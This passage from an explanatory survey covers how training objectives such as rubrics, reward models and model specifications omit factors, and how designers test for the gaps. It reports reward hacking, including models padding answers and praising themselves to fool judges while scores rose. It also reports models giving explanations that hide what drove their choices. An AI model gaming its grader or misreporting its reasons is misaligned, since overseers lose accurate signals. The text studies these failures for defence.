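| Says to heat the rice until it is steaming throughout | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Says to chill leftovers within an hour | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Suggests adding a splash of water | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids advising people to leave rice out overnight | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **1.00** |

Suppose the long answer also falsely claims that freezing kills all the bacteria in rice, and uses five times as many words. It still gets full marks, because no criterion covers other false claims or length. If these were the only two answers in the group, training would make answers like the long one more likely, including its false claim and padding.

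Rubrics can also fail through their weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In the rice example, an answer that omits the heating instruction but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that gives the heating instruction and avoids the pitfall but omits the other two points gets the same score. Designers can group criteria so that an answer earns nothing unless it meets them all, but this fixes only the trade-off between listed criteria.

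Despite these faults, rubrics were a better training signal than a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, Gunjal and colleagues report scores of 23.9% after training on such ratings and 35.9% after training with rubrics. The score fell to 32.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics had no reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria also did worse than a separate rubric for each prompt, because it missed what each question needed.

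### What happens to qualities outside the rubric

HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a higher score on it does not show whether qualities that rubrics tend to omit got worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues examined those qualities by having GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judge answers both with and without the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions and compared its answers before and after training.

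The researchers first separated errors by the training judge from gaps in the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, graded answers in medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or implied a claim without stating it.

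Using a better training judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
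| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on independently checking that a claim was true or on something being absent. This is probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

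The model's HealthBench score kept improving during the same run. Most of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of content, so the score would have seemed to confirm the objective to a developer who used it as an independent check. Testing an objective against a second one cannot reveal gaps that both share.

Mahmoud and colleagues present the link with the rubrics' structure as a correlation. They did not add criteria for errors and padding to see whether the decline stopped, and they trained only once in each setting. The judges without rubrics were also models, which may share a bias toward short answers. But all three agreed on the direction of each change, and the increase in incorrect claims does not depend on a preference about length.

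### Adding criteria during training

A rubric's writer cannot foresee every habit a model will learn in training. In earlier work, models learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria to the rubric during training.

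For each prompt, one method pairs eight answers from the model in training with eight from a comparison model, which is either the model before training or its most recent earlier version. Another model reads each pair, looks for differences the rubric does not cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the original ones for that training step.

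Suppose a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only the fact that limewater turns milky. Two answers state this fact, but one adds that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks. Comparing them can produce a new criterion against irrelevant detail.

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect a training step. Let *g*ᵤ be the change to the model that the true reward would call for and *g*ᵣ the change that the rubric calls for. If the true reward is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail criteria, then

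‖*g*ᵤ − *g*ᵣ‖ ≤ √(E[‖∇ log π‖²]) × ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁.

The last term is the total size of the weights on the omitted criteria. The term before it measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to small changes in the model. Halving the omitted weight therefore halves the largest possible error. Nobody can calculate this limit in practice, because nobody knows the weights of the missing criteria. The limit also applies only to a single step, and small errors in the same direction can add up over thousands of steps.

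On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the trained model's win rate rose from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 54.0% or 55.0% with the added criteria, depending on the comparison model. Adding a fixed set of general requirements instead gave 44.4%. Criteria drawn from one answer at a time gave 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to help.

The method can find only qualities that differ between the two answers, much as learning features from people's choices can find only qualities that vary. If both answers omit a warning about a dangerous gas, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion for that warning. The comparing model is also instructed not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge.

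Other researchers try to complete the rubric before training. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studies systems that generate many candidate criteria from source documents, then select a few for the rubric. Many of the criteria missing from the final rubric were already among the candidates, but the system ranked them too low. The exact figures are provisional because a model from the same family as the generators decided which criteria matched, and people did not validate its decisions. Still, the result suggests that the system sometimes leaves out a criterion because it chooses redundant ones over those that would cover something new.

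A system for filling gaps may also exclude unstated factors by design. *Rubricon* (2026) instructs a model to add a criterion only if it traces back to something the user wrote. This keeps the model from inventing requirements, but it also excludes any factor the user never mentioned, such as temperature. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric as written and scores a random selection of its criteria at each step. This makes any one version harder to exploit but doesn't add qualities missing from the full rubric.

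### Complete lists that do not settle the answer

A rubric can list every quality that matters and still not determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to a campus. One describes two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric lists all four qualities but gives them no weights. If each of the first reply's two qualities has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has 0.15, the first reply scores 0.70 and the second 0.30, but swapping the weights reverses the result.

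If each of two answers is better in some respect and the rubric doesn't say how to weigh the criteria, a model that picks a winner has added a trade-off of its own. Pan and colleagues gave six models exact scores and a rule against choosing a winner in such conflicts. The models still chose one in 9–81% of 1,345 cases. Whenever a model chose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown, it chose the one that was better on more criteria, although the rule explicitly banned counting them. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

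If nobody has specified a trade-off, a model cannot work it out by reasoning. When researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol ordinary text and no rule for conflicts, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases. The researchers recommend that judges declare any trade-off they add. A designer could then accept or correct it, provided the declared trade-off is the one that decided the result.

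### Looking for gaps in a model specification

A *model specification* or *constitution*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, covers a model's behaviour across all tasks. Developers use such documents to produce and grade training data, so a gap in one can affect millions of conversations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere searched for gaps by looking for requests on which models disagree. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. One example is a request for a one-sided board presentation, where doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice.

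Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, a model described seven possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each answer to one of these descriptions. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

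Disagreement between models that one company trained to follow the same document is more informative than disagreement between different companies' models, which may only reflect different policies. If the document clearly settles a case, training should push all the models towards the same kind of answer. If it doesn't cover the case or gives conflicting instructions, the answer depends on other influences, which can differ from model to model.

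To test this reasoning, the researchers had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each row below covers 1,000 requests, and an OpenAI model fails a request if most judges considered its answer non-compliant or unclear.

| Requests | All five models pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
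| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

It was more common for all five models to fail to comply when their answers differed. If the document were clear, more varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complied, so this suggests that in some cases no answer could satisfy the whole text. For example, some requests for risky information could serve legitimate research. Refusing them conflicts with the principle "assume best intentions", but answering them conflicts with safety principles, and the section on restricted content does not list the risk in question.

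Disagreement can also reveal distinctions that the document does not make. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer, though some would clearly have been more useful.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the response complied because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be accurate. The document did not specify whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

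Disagreement between models does not prove that there is a gap in the specification. A small model may misapply a clear rule, and a company may deliberately leave room for different answers. Agreement between models also proves little. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec told them to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with principles about factual accuracy, but the models may have broken a rule that was clear enough. Designers can best use disagreement to select a manageable number of cases for people to read.

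### Detailed rules or general judgement

A company that finds a gap can add a rule for it or rely on the model's judgement. OpenAI does both in its Model Spec. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2025 version contained specific headings such as "Avoid regulated advice" and worked examples, including one in which the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns. The model was also supposed to behave like a "conscientious employee" and respect the "letter and spirit" of instructions.

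Anthropic leans further towards judgement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, explains the reasons for its guidance, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argues that they cannot cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly.

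Rules are most justified where a default guess is unreliable and a mistake would be serious. In the *AM-Bench* experiments, agents almost always respected the constraints they were given, but almost never respected those left out of their instructions. An outsider can also check whether a model broke a written rule, but only if the wording is precise. For example, the judges disagreed about whether the rule "Avoid regulated advice" required a disclaimer on an educational example of a bank's lending formula.

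Adding rules can also create problems. Each new rule can conflict with an old one, and Yang and colleagues found that models followed individual requirements less reliably as prompts grew longer. Training on a specification differs from putting it in a prompt, so that result may not fully apply to training. Rules also don't cover cases that nobody foresaw, so the model has to use some judgement there, whether or not the company intended it to.

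Explaining the reason for a rule can help when the rule doesn't clearly cover a case. Suppose an AI assistant that orders dinner is given the rule "never order from a restaurant without a hygiene rating". The rule doesn't settle whether the assistant may order from a home cook who sells meals through the app. If the designer adds that the aim is to avoid food poisoning, the assistant can ask how the cook stores the food. But this makes the assistant's behaviour less predictable, and a new version of the model may draw a different conclusion from the same reason. The designer has to test each version's behaviour, because reading the instructions isn't enough to reveal such differences.

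## Testing whether a trained system responds to every factor

An assistant's instructions don't determine how it will behave, so the designer has to give the trained assistant some options and see which it chooses. If its choices never change when a meal's temperature changes, the assistant is ignoring temperature, even if the written objective mentions it.

### Changing one factor at a time

The two options in a *matched pair* differ in only one factor. To test whether the dinner assistant responds to temperature, the designer offers it two bowls of noodles, one hot and one cold, that both cost $11 and arrive in 20 minutes. If the assistant picks each bowl about half the time, it is not responding to temperature.

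That result could mean that the objective omits temperature, or that the listing describes it in words the assistant fails to connect with the food. If the designer adds "arrives cold" to the listing and the assistant then prefers the hot bowl, the assistant only needed better information.

An assistant can also pass the test with the wrong weight. If it deducts one point for a cold meal when the user would deduct five, it will always pick the hot noodles over the cold ones but still order from the canteen across the city. The designer can measure the weight by lowering the price of the cold noodles until the assistant switches. This assistant switches once they are more than $1 cheaper, while the user would switch only if they were more than $5 cheaper.

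*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) measured such weights in twelve language models. Each model read a traveller's request and recommended one of five invented hotels, and was given 3,024 such sets of hotels. The researchers randomised each hotel's place in the list and seven of its attributes. As with matching, this makes hotels with and without an eco-certificate alike on average in everything else over thousands of choices, so any difference in how often the models recommend them comes from the certificate.

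| Change to a hotel | Change in its chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −3.7 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 |

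A small test can miss a real effect. Before concluding that the models ignored management responses, the researchers ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They had set the threshold at 1.5 points, and the data ruled out anything larger. Ignoring management responses may still be harmless if travellers value a responsive manager only as a sign of good service, which the guest rating already reflects.

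The averages hide large differences between models. An eco-certificate raised a hotel's chances by 0.2 points in one model and 29.9 in another, so a designer has to test the model that will serve users. Overall, the models gave eco-certificates more weight than human travellers typically do. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for other features of a hotel stay. In that study, Llama 3.3 70B greatly overestimated the importance of the cancellation policy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human value.

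Every hotel in the experiment by Baig and colleagues had four stars and was near the city centre, so the results don't show how the models treat location or star rating. The seven attributes allowed 432 different hotels and about 122 billion sets of five hotels. Averaging the results could easily hide an effect that appears only in a rare combination.

### Matched pairs for reward models

Developers train a *reward model* on human judgements to score a language model's answers, then use its scores as an objective in further training. For a reward model, a matched pair is an answer and a rewritten version of it.

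*DynaCF* (2026) uses such pairs to test changes that should not matter. It starts with two answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The *margin* is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. The method then rewrites the preferred answer, keeping its content but changing surface properties such as formatting, length or tone. If *m* is the original margin and *m*′ the margin after rewriting, the method records

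Δ = |*m* − *m*′|,

and counts a *preference flip* if *m*′ is below zero. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, a margin of 0.8. Without its bullet points, the preferred answer scores only 0.9. The margin is now −0.3, a change of 1.1, and the reward model favours the answer that people rejected.

When the factor being tested should matter, a small change in the margin is a bad result. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs of answers in which one relevant attribute gets better or worse while the others stay fixed. A designer needs these pairs as well as pairs that vary an irrelevant attribute, because a reward model may react to bullet points and also fail to react when a false claim replaces a true one.

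Recent results show that these faults are common enough to look for but hard to predict. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that the reward models it used for comparison clearly favoured shorter answers on mathematical problems. Training on the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made answers longer. *BiasReducer* (2026) tried correcting five reward models for various attributes, and the most useful corrections differed across the models and the three benchmarks, so a list of faults from one model may not apply to another.

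*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for faults in reward models that nobody has listed. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers, generated possible explanations for a model's scores, and kept those that held up when they altered the answers. This left six patterns that the model might be rewarding without good reason. The researchers then had GPT-4o add such patterns to rejected answers without improving their content, and trained three reward models on the results. All three did better on two tests of bias and largely kept their general accuracy.

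Changing only one thing in a text is difficult. A shorter answer usually leaves something out, and a language model that rewrites an answer in a friendlier tone may also soften a warning. Designers should therefore read a sample of the pairs of original and edited texts before trusting the result.

### Optimise and inspect

Someone has to think of temperature before a matched pair can test for it. The *optimise-and-inspect* test has no such requirement, because it lets the objective choose the examples and asks people what is wrong with them:

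1. In simulation, search as hard as possible for the options that the objective scores highest.
2. Collect other options from earlier in the search, when the scores were lower.
3. Mix them all together and have people judge them without seeing the scores.
4. If people's ratings fall as the scores rise, ask them what got worse, and write down their answers as candidate factors.

The search in the test should be at least as strong as the one the system will use in practice, because a weaker search may not reveal that the objective omits a factor. In the earlier example with four competing factors, the user ended up worse off than at the start only when the search came close to the objective's maximum. Judges who compared the starting dinners with those from the middle of the search would therefore approve the objective.

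Hiding the scores keeps them from influencing the judges. A blind comparison also turns testers' misgivings into ratings that managers can weigh against the metrics. Some OpenAI testers had such misgivings about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Models can replace the judges at lower cost, as in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues. However, a model's judgments may leave out the same factors as the objective, particularly if both were learned from similar data.

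An automated search can also look for particular faults. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that makes small changes to the wording of a pair of answers without changing their meaning. At each step it calculates which changes would move the reward model's scores most, and it stops when the model's preference flips. This finds cases where the score changes even though the quality doesn't. An omitted factor instead lets quality fall without changing the score, and no search can detect that without a measure of quality from outside the objective.

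The test can also miss factors that the simulation leaves out. If the simulated restaurants always serve hot food, the judges will never see a cold dinner to object to. The designer should order some of the winning meals and have people eat them. Even then, judges will miss harms that take months to appear, and a search that optimizes heavily for a model's predictions of human approval may find answers that look better to the judges than they are.

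### A short test that certifies agreement

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) sought a short set of questions, like a driving test, that would certify whether a robot's behaviour agrees with a person's values. They call a robot *exactly aligned* with a person in a given environment if everything it does is optimal under that person's reward function. It is ε-aligned if, from every starting state, the value it achieves under that function is at most ε below the best possible.

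Suppose the person and the robot both score outcomes by adding up the same features, but perhaps with different weights. Each time she prefers an action *a* to an action *b*, the robot's weights *w*′ must satisfy

*w*′ · (Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0,

where Φₐ and Φ_b are the expected totals of each feature if the robot takes that action first and then behaves as she would want. Together, these inequalities define the set of weights that produce the right behaviour. Many of them follow from others, and removing those leaves a short test.

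In one example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a green square. The tester's reward is 50 for the green square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which represents water. Two questions are enough to test the robot, which must prefer going to the green square over wandering across more white ones and must prefer white squares to water.

The choice among the three original dinners also depends on two conditions. Suppose the assistant deducts *p* points per dollar, *t* points per ten minutes and *c* points for a cold meal. It ranks the noodles above the curry if *p* > 0.5*t*, and above the canteen's meal if 4*p* < 2.5*t* + *c*. Any assistant that meets both conditions orders the noodles, as the user would from this menu.

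An assistant that passes the test may still ignore temperature. With *p* = 0.6, *t* = 1 and *c* = 0, it passes because its penalty for waiting is high enough to rule out the canteen. If a nearby kitchen then offers a cold meal for $8 in 20 minutes, the assistant deducts 6.8 points for that meal and 8.6 for the noodles, so it orders the cold meal. The user would deduct 15 and 13, so she would stay with the noodles. The test covered only one environment, where the assistant could choose correctly without accounting for temperature.

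Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests are enough to establish ε-alignment in every environment that has the same states and reward function. But the tester must be able to build any test environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which nobody can do for a system that acts in the real world.

The short tests depend on several assumptions. An exact guarantee requires the tester to know her own reward function. Brown and colleagues think their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot share the same features. They think it may be reasonable because robots can now detect when their features don't explain a person's behaviour, as in the work of Bobu and colleagues. However, that method can miss a factor when the listed features happen to fit the person's behaviour without it. If neither the tester nor the robot has a feature for temperature, no question in the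 test will concern temperature.

The robot must also act consistently on some reward function. Without this assumption, a tester who can only watch the robot act can never be certain from a finite number of observations, because a robot that chooses at random may get every answer right. For example, an assistant that picks the right meal 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten questions.

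Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave language models the same choice between two options twelve times, changing only how they presented it. On average, any two of the twelve answers agreed 73% of the time, so a model could pass a short test on one run and fail it on the next.

Brown and colleagues tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. When they used a simulated person whose reward function they knew, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one used only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

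### Asking the system what it considered

Designers can ask a language model for the reasons behind its choices, which takes far less work than running thousands of comparisons. Researchers have checked whether the stated reasons match the factors that actually affected the models' choices.

Freedman and Toni had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. The researchers used earlier choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the attribute with the largest estimated weight only 61.0% of the time.

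The models' answers disagreed with the estimate in 42.0% of cases when two attributes had almost equal influence, but in 11.0% when one attribute clearly dominated. The researchers also tested 314 mismatches directly by removing information. Removing the attribute that the estimate identified changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model had named.

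In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, a hotel's place in the list appeared in at most 0.7% of the models' stated reasons, though it accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on their choices. Chain membership appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons, though it accounted for 2.0% of the influence across all the models. The second kind of mismatch is more dangerous for a completeness check, because a designer who reads that an assistant "considered freshness and temperature" when ordering may tick off a factor that never affects its choices.

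*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions without the model mentioning them. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For many applications, the method then creates one version that emphasises a feature and one that removes it, and gives both to the model under test. The method reports a feature if the feature shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.

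Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion to one loan application reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model justified both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio, calling it a serious problem in one and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The method, which compares pairs of applications like these, also found effects that nobody had specified in advance, such as one model's preference for Spanish speakers in hiring. It is designed to find factors that affect a decision but don't appear in the explanation. A designer could use the same kind of pairs to find omitted factors by looking for features that people care about but that don't change the decision.

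Models that reason at length before answering give more reliable explanations, but their reasoning still leaves things out. Freedman and Toni cite Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as evidence that a model's stated reasons may be only loosely connected to what drove its choice. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same problem on standard test questions that contain no planted hints. Whether a model mentions an influence can also depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles that contained hints and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

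The most encouraging evidence comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), in which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 fictional people. Each person made one kind of choice, such as which flat to buy, using randomly assigned weights for five attributes. The training data contained only the choices, so the models could not have read the weights anywhere. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After further training on examples of correct reports, it rose to about 0.75.

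A correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half the variation in the weights unexplained. The researchers also gave the models five attributes to report on and discarded answers that invented others, so the experiment did not test whether a model can name a factor missing from the list. A designer can use a model's explanation to find factors to test with matched pairs, but the explanation shouldn't replace the test.

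### Proofs about what a passed test allows

The evidence so far concerns particular tests and systems. Cross and colleagues instead ask what could go wrong with an agent that has passed an idealised test. In their model, developers train an agent until its way of valuing outcomes, *g*, is close to the human one, *f*. The agent then optimises the world for *g* with ever greater power. They call *g* *catastrophic* if this optimisation drives the expected value of *f* to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and optimisation method.

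In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of outcomes, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the test guarantees that *f* and *g* differ on at most a share β of them. Theorem 4.1 applies when people value some outcomes more than others but give none of them the maximum value of 1. A catastrophic *g* then exists if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of outcomes. The test therefore rules out catastrophe only if it requires *f* and *g* to agree on every outcome.

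Their example is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches, one for each train.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people on three of the four outcomes but ranks the crash first. The general proof also takes the outcome that people consider worst and raises the agent's value for it to 1, above every other outcome.

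Cross and colleagues describe a kind of optimiser that, when all outcomes start out equally likely, gives each one a probability proportional to exp(*kg*), where *k* is the optimiser's power. At *k* = 0, the junction has a 25% chance of a crash and an expected human value of 0.5. At *k* = 10, the chance of a crash is about 70% and the expected value is 0.26. At *k* = 50, the chance of a crash is over 99%.

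Ten switches would give 1,024 outcomes, and a disagreement about one outcome would affect less than 0.1% of them. A designer who checked 100 outcomes at random would miss it about 90% of the time. Asking the agent for its highest-scoring outcome would reveal the crash immediately, which is the main advantage of inspecting top-scoring outcomes over sampling at random.

The result is less severe if people rate some outcomes as perfect. If both trains going straight were worth 1, the agent could not value the crash more highly, so a catastrophic agent would also have to undervalue the perfect outcome, and would disagree with people on at least two of the four outcomes. Theorem 4.2 gives the general threshold as the number of perfect outcomes plus one, divided by the total number of outcomes, provided that *f* takes at least three different values. An agent below that threshold may still value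 the crash and the perfect outcome equally, and some optimisers would then choose the crash.

Theorem 5.1 applies to a continuous world, in which outcomes can vary by any amount within fixed limits. The test draws outcomes at random and guarantees that the probability of *f* and *g* differing by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic *g* exists for any α and β above zero. Their *g* copies *f* almost everywhere but adds a narrow spike at the worst outcome, along with some smaller adjustments. If the spike covers a millionth of the probability, 1,000 random checks will miss it 99.9% of the time. A sufficiently powerful optimiser will still find the spike, because it searches for the highest value.

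A low rate of disagreement on random samples puts no limit on the harm the system could do once it starts choosing for itself. Inspecting the options it scores highest helps only if the test's search is strong enough to find an option that it scores far too highly.

### When every factor counts

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent whose objective includes every factor people care about and always increases when one of them improves. This agent would pass a matched-pair test on each factor, and its objective can be wrong only in how it trades the factors off against each other.

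One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. The *trade-off frontier* is the set of results where it cannot improve one attribute without making the other worse. Every point on the frontier is the best possible result for some objective that values both attributes. This includes the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is at its minimum.

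Suppose meals and satisfaction each have a minimum of 0, their squares can add up to at most 100, and people value their sum. The best result has both at 7.07, for a total of 14.1. An agent that weighs meals ten times as heavily as satisfaction will choose 9.95 for meals and about 1 for satisfaction, for a total of 10.9. Other objectives that increase with both attributes can lead an agent to reduce satisfaction to 0, for a total of 10.

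Theorem 6.1 states that, when the possible results are bounded, full optimisation of such an objective can hold human value at or below a level η if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. If designers can describe the frontier and would accept its worst point, wrong trade-offs alone cannot guarantee a result worse than that point. If they would not accept it, they have to test the weights as well as the list of factors. The dinner designer can test the weights by finding the price at which the assistant gives up hot food.

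Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spike in the continuous case as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to serve people well. Training tends to favour simple functions, which may make spikes unlikely, but estimating their probability would require knowing exactly which functions a given training method favours. The theorems also concern unlimited optimisation, and Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation in response.

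### What to record after a pass

Suppose the dinner assistant chose the hot meal in all 200 matched pairs, with prices from $8 to $20 and delivery times from 10 to 60 minutes. The designer can record that it responds to temperature over those ranges. If he also found that it switches to cold food at about the same discount as the user would, he can record that it gives temperature roughly the same weight as the user does.

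The record doesn't cover variety, which no pair tested, or a two-hour delivery, which was outside the range tested. It also goes out of date when the developer updates the model or gives it a new way to find meals, because either change can affect what the assistant responds to or which meals it can choose. The designer then has to rerun the old pairs and add new ones for any factor that can now vary.

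## Acting safely when the objective may be incomplete

Even if a designer reruns every matched pair after each update, the objective may still omit a factor that no pair tested. Some researchers therefore design systems to be safer when the objective is incomplete. Such a system might treat its objective as evidence of what people want, avoid changes nobody asked for, optimize its score less aggressively, or let people stop it when things get worse.

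### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to travel to a target. She expects grass lawns and dirt paths, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Her test area contains no lava, and her reward has no term for it. When the robot later encounters lava on the shortest route, it drives into the lava.

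A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour in Alice's tests. Her reward is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. *Inverse reward design* builds this reasoning into the robot. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if that reward leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(β *w*\* · φ̃).

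Here *w̃* is the set of weights she wrote, *w*\* is the set she really wants, and φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows *w̃* in the training environment. The number β reflects how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of intended weights:

P(*w*\* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*\*) exp(β *w*\* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*\*),

where P(*w*\*) is the robot's belief before it saw her reward, and *Z*(*w*\*) adjusts for how well all the rewards she could have written would have done in that environment.

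No route through Alice's test area crosses lava, so any weight *w*\* gives to lava is multiplied by zero, and her reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The robot does learn something about grass and dirt from the same calculation, because her reward affected how much of each it crossed.

Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The route through the lava takes 10 steps, 3 of them on lava, and the route around it takes 16. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

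| Points per lava square | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 25 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| −10 | −20 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

A robot that maximises its average score across its hypotheses about what Alice wants still crosses the lava, because one of those hypotheses is that she likes it to cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine inverse reward design with risk-averse planning, which makes the robot avoid places whose value is very uncertain. For example, a robot that judges each route by its lowest score under any hypothesis will choose a route whose lowest score is 4 over one whose lowest score is −20.

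The tests used simulated grids. In some versions the robot had a detector for each kind of terrain. In others it had no lava detector, only raw readings that differed by terrain. The cautious robot avoided lava even then, and it did much better overall than a robot that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always matched in training began to differ, so that some squares registered as the target on only one of them. The cautious robot went to a square that registered as the target on both.

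A dinner assistant built this way would take into account that its designer wrote the score when both available restaurants served hot food. If it can tell from its data that the canteen's meals are unlike the food at those restaurants, it will avoid them. But until it learns more, it may also reject an excellent new restaurant simply because the food is unfamiliar.

A designer can give the system more information by writing several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then treats them all as evidence about the one reward the designer intended. This reduced the burden on designers and improved performance. A designer who wrote one score for the nearby restaurants and another for the whole city would have a second chance to think of temperature.

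### When the right objective is not among the candidates

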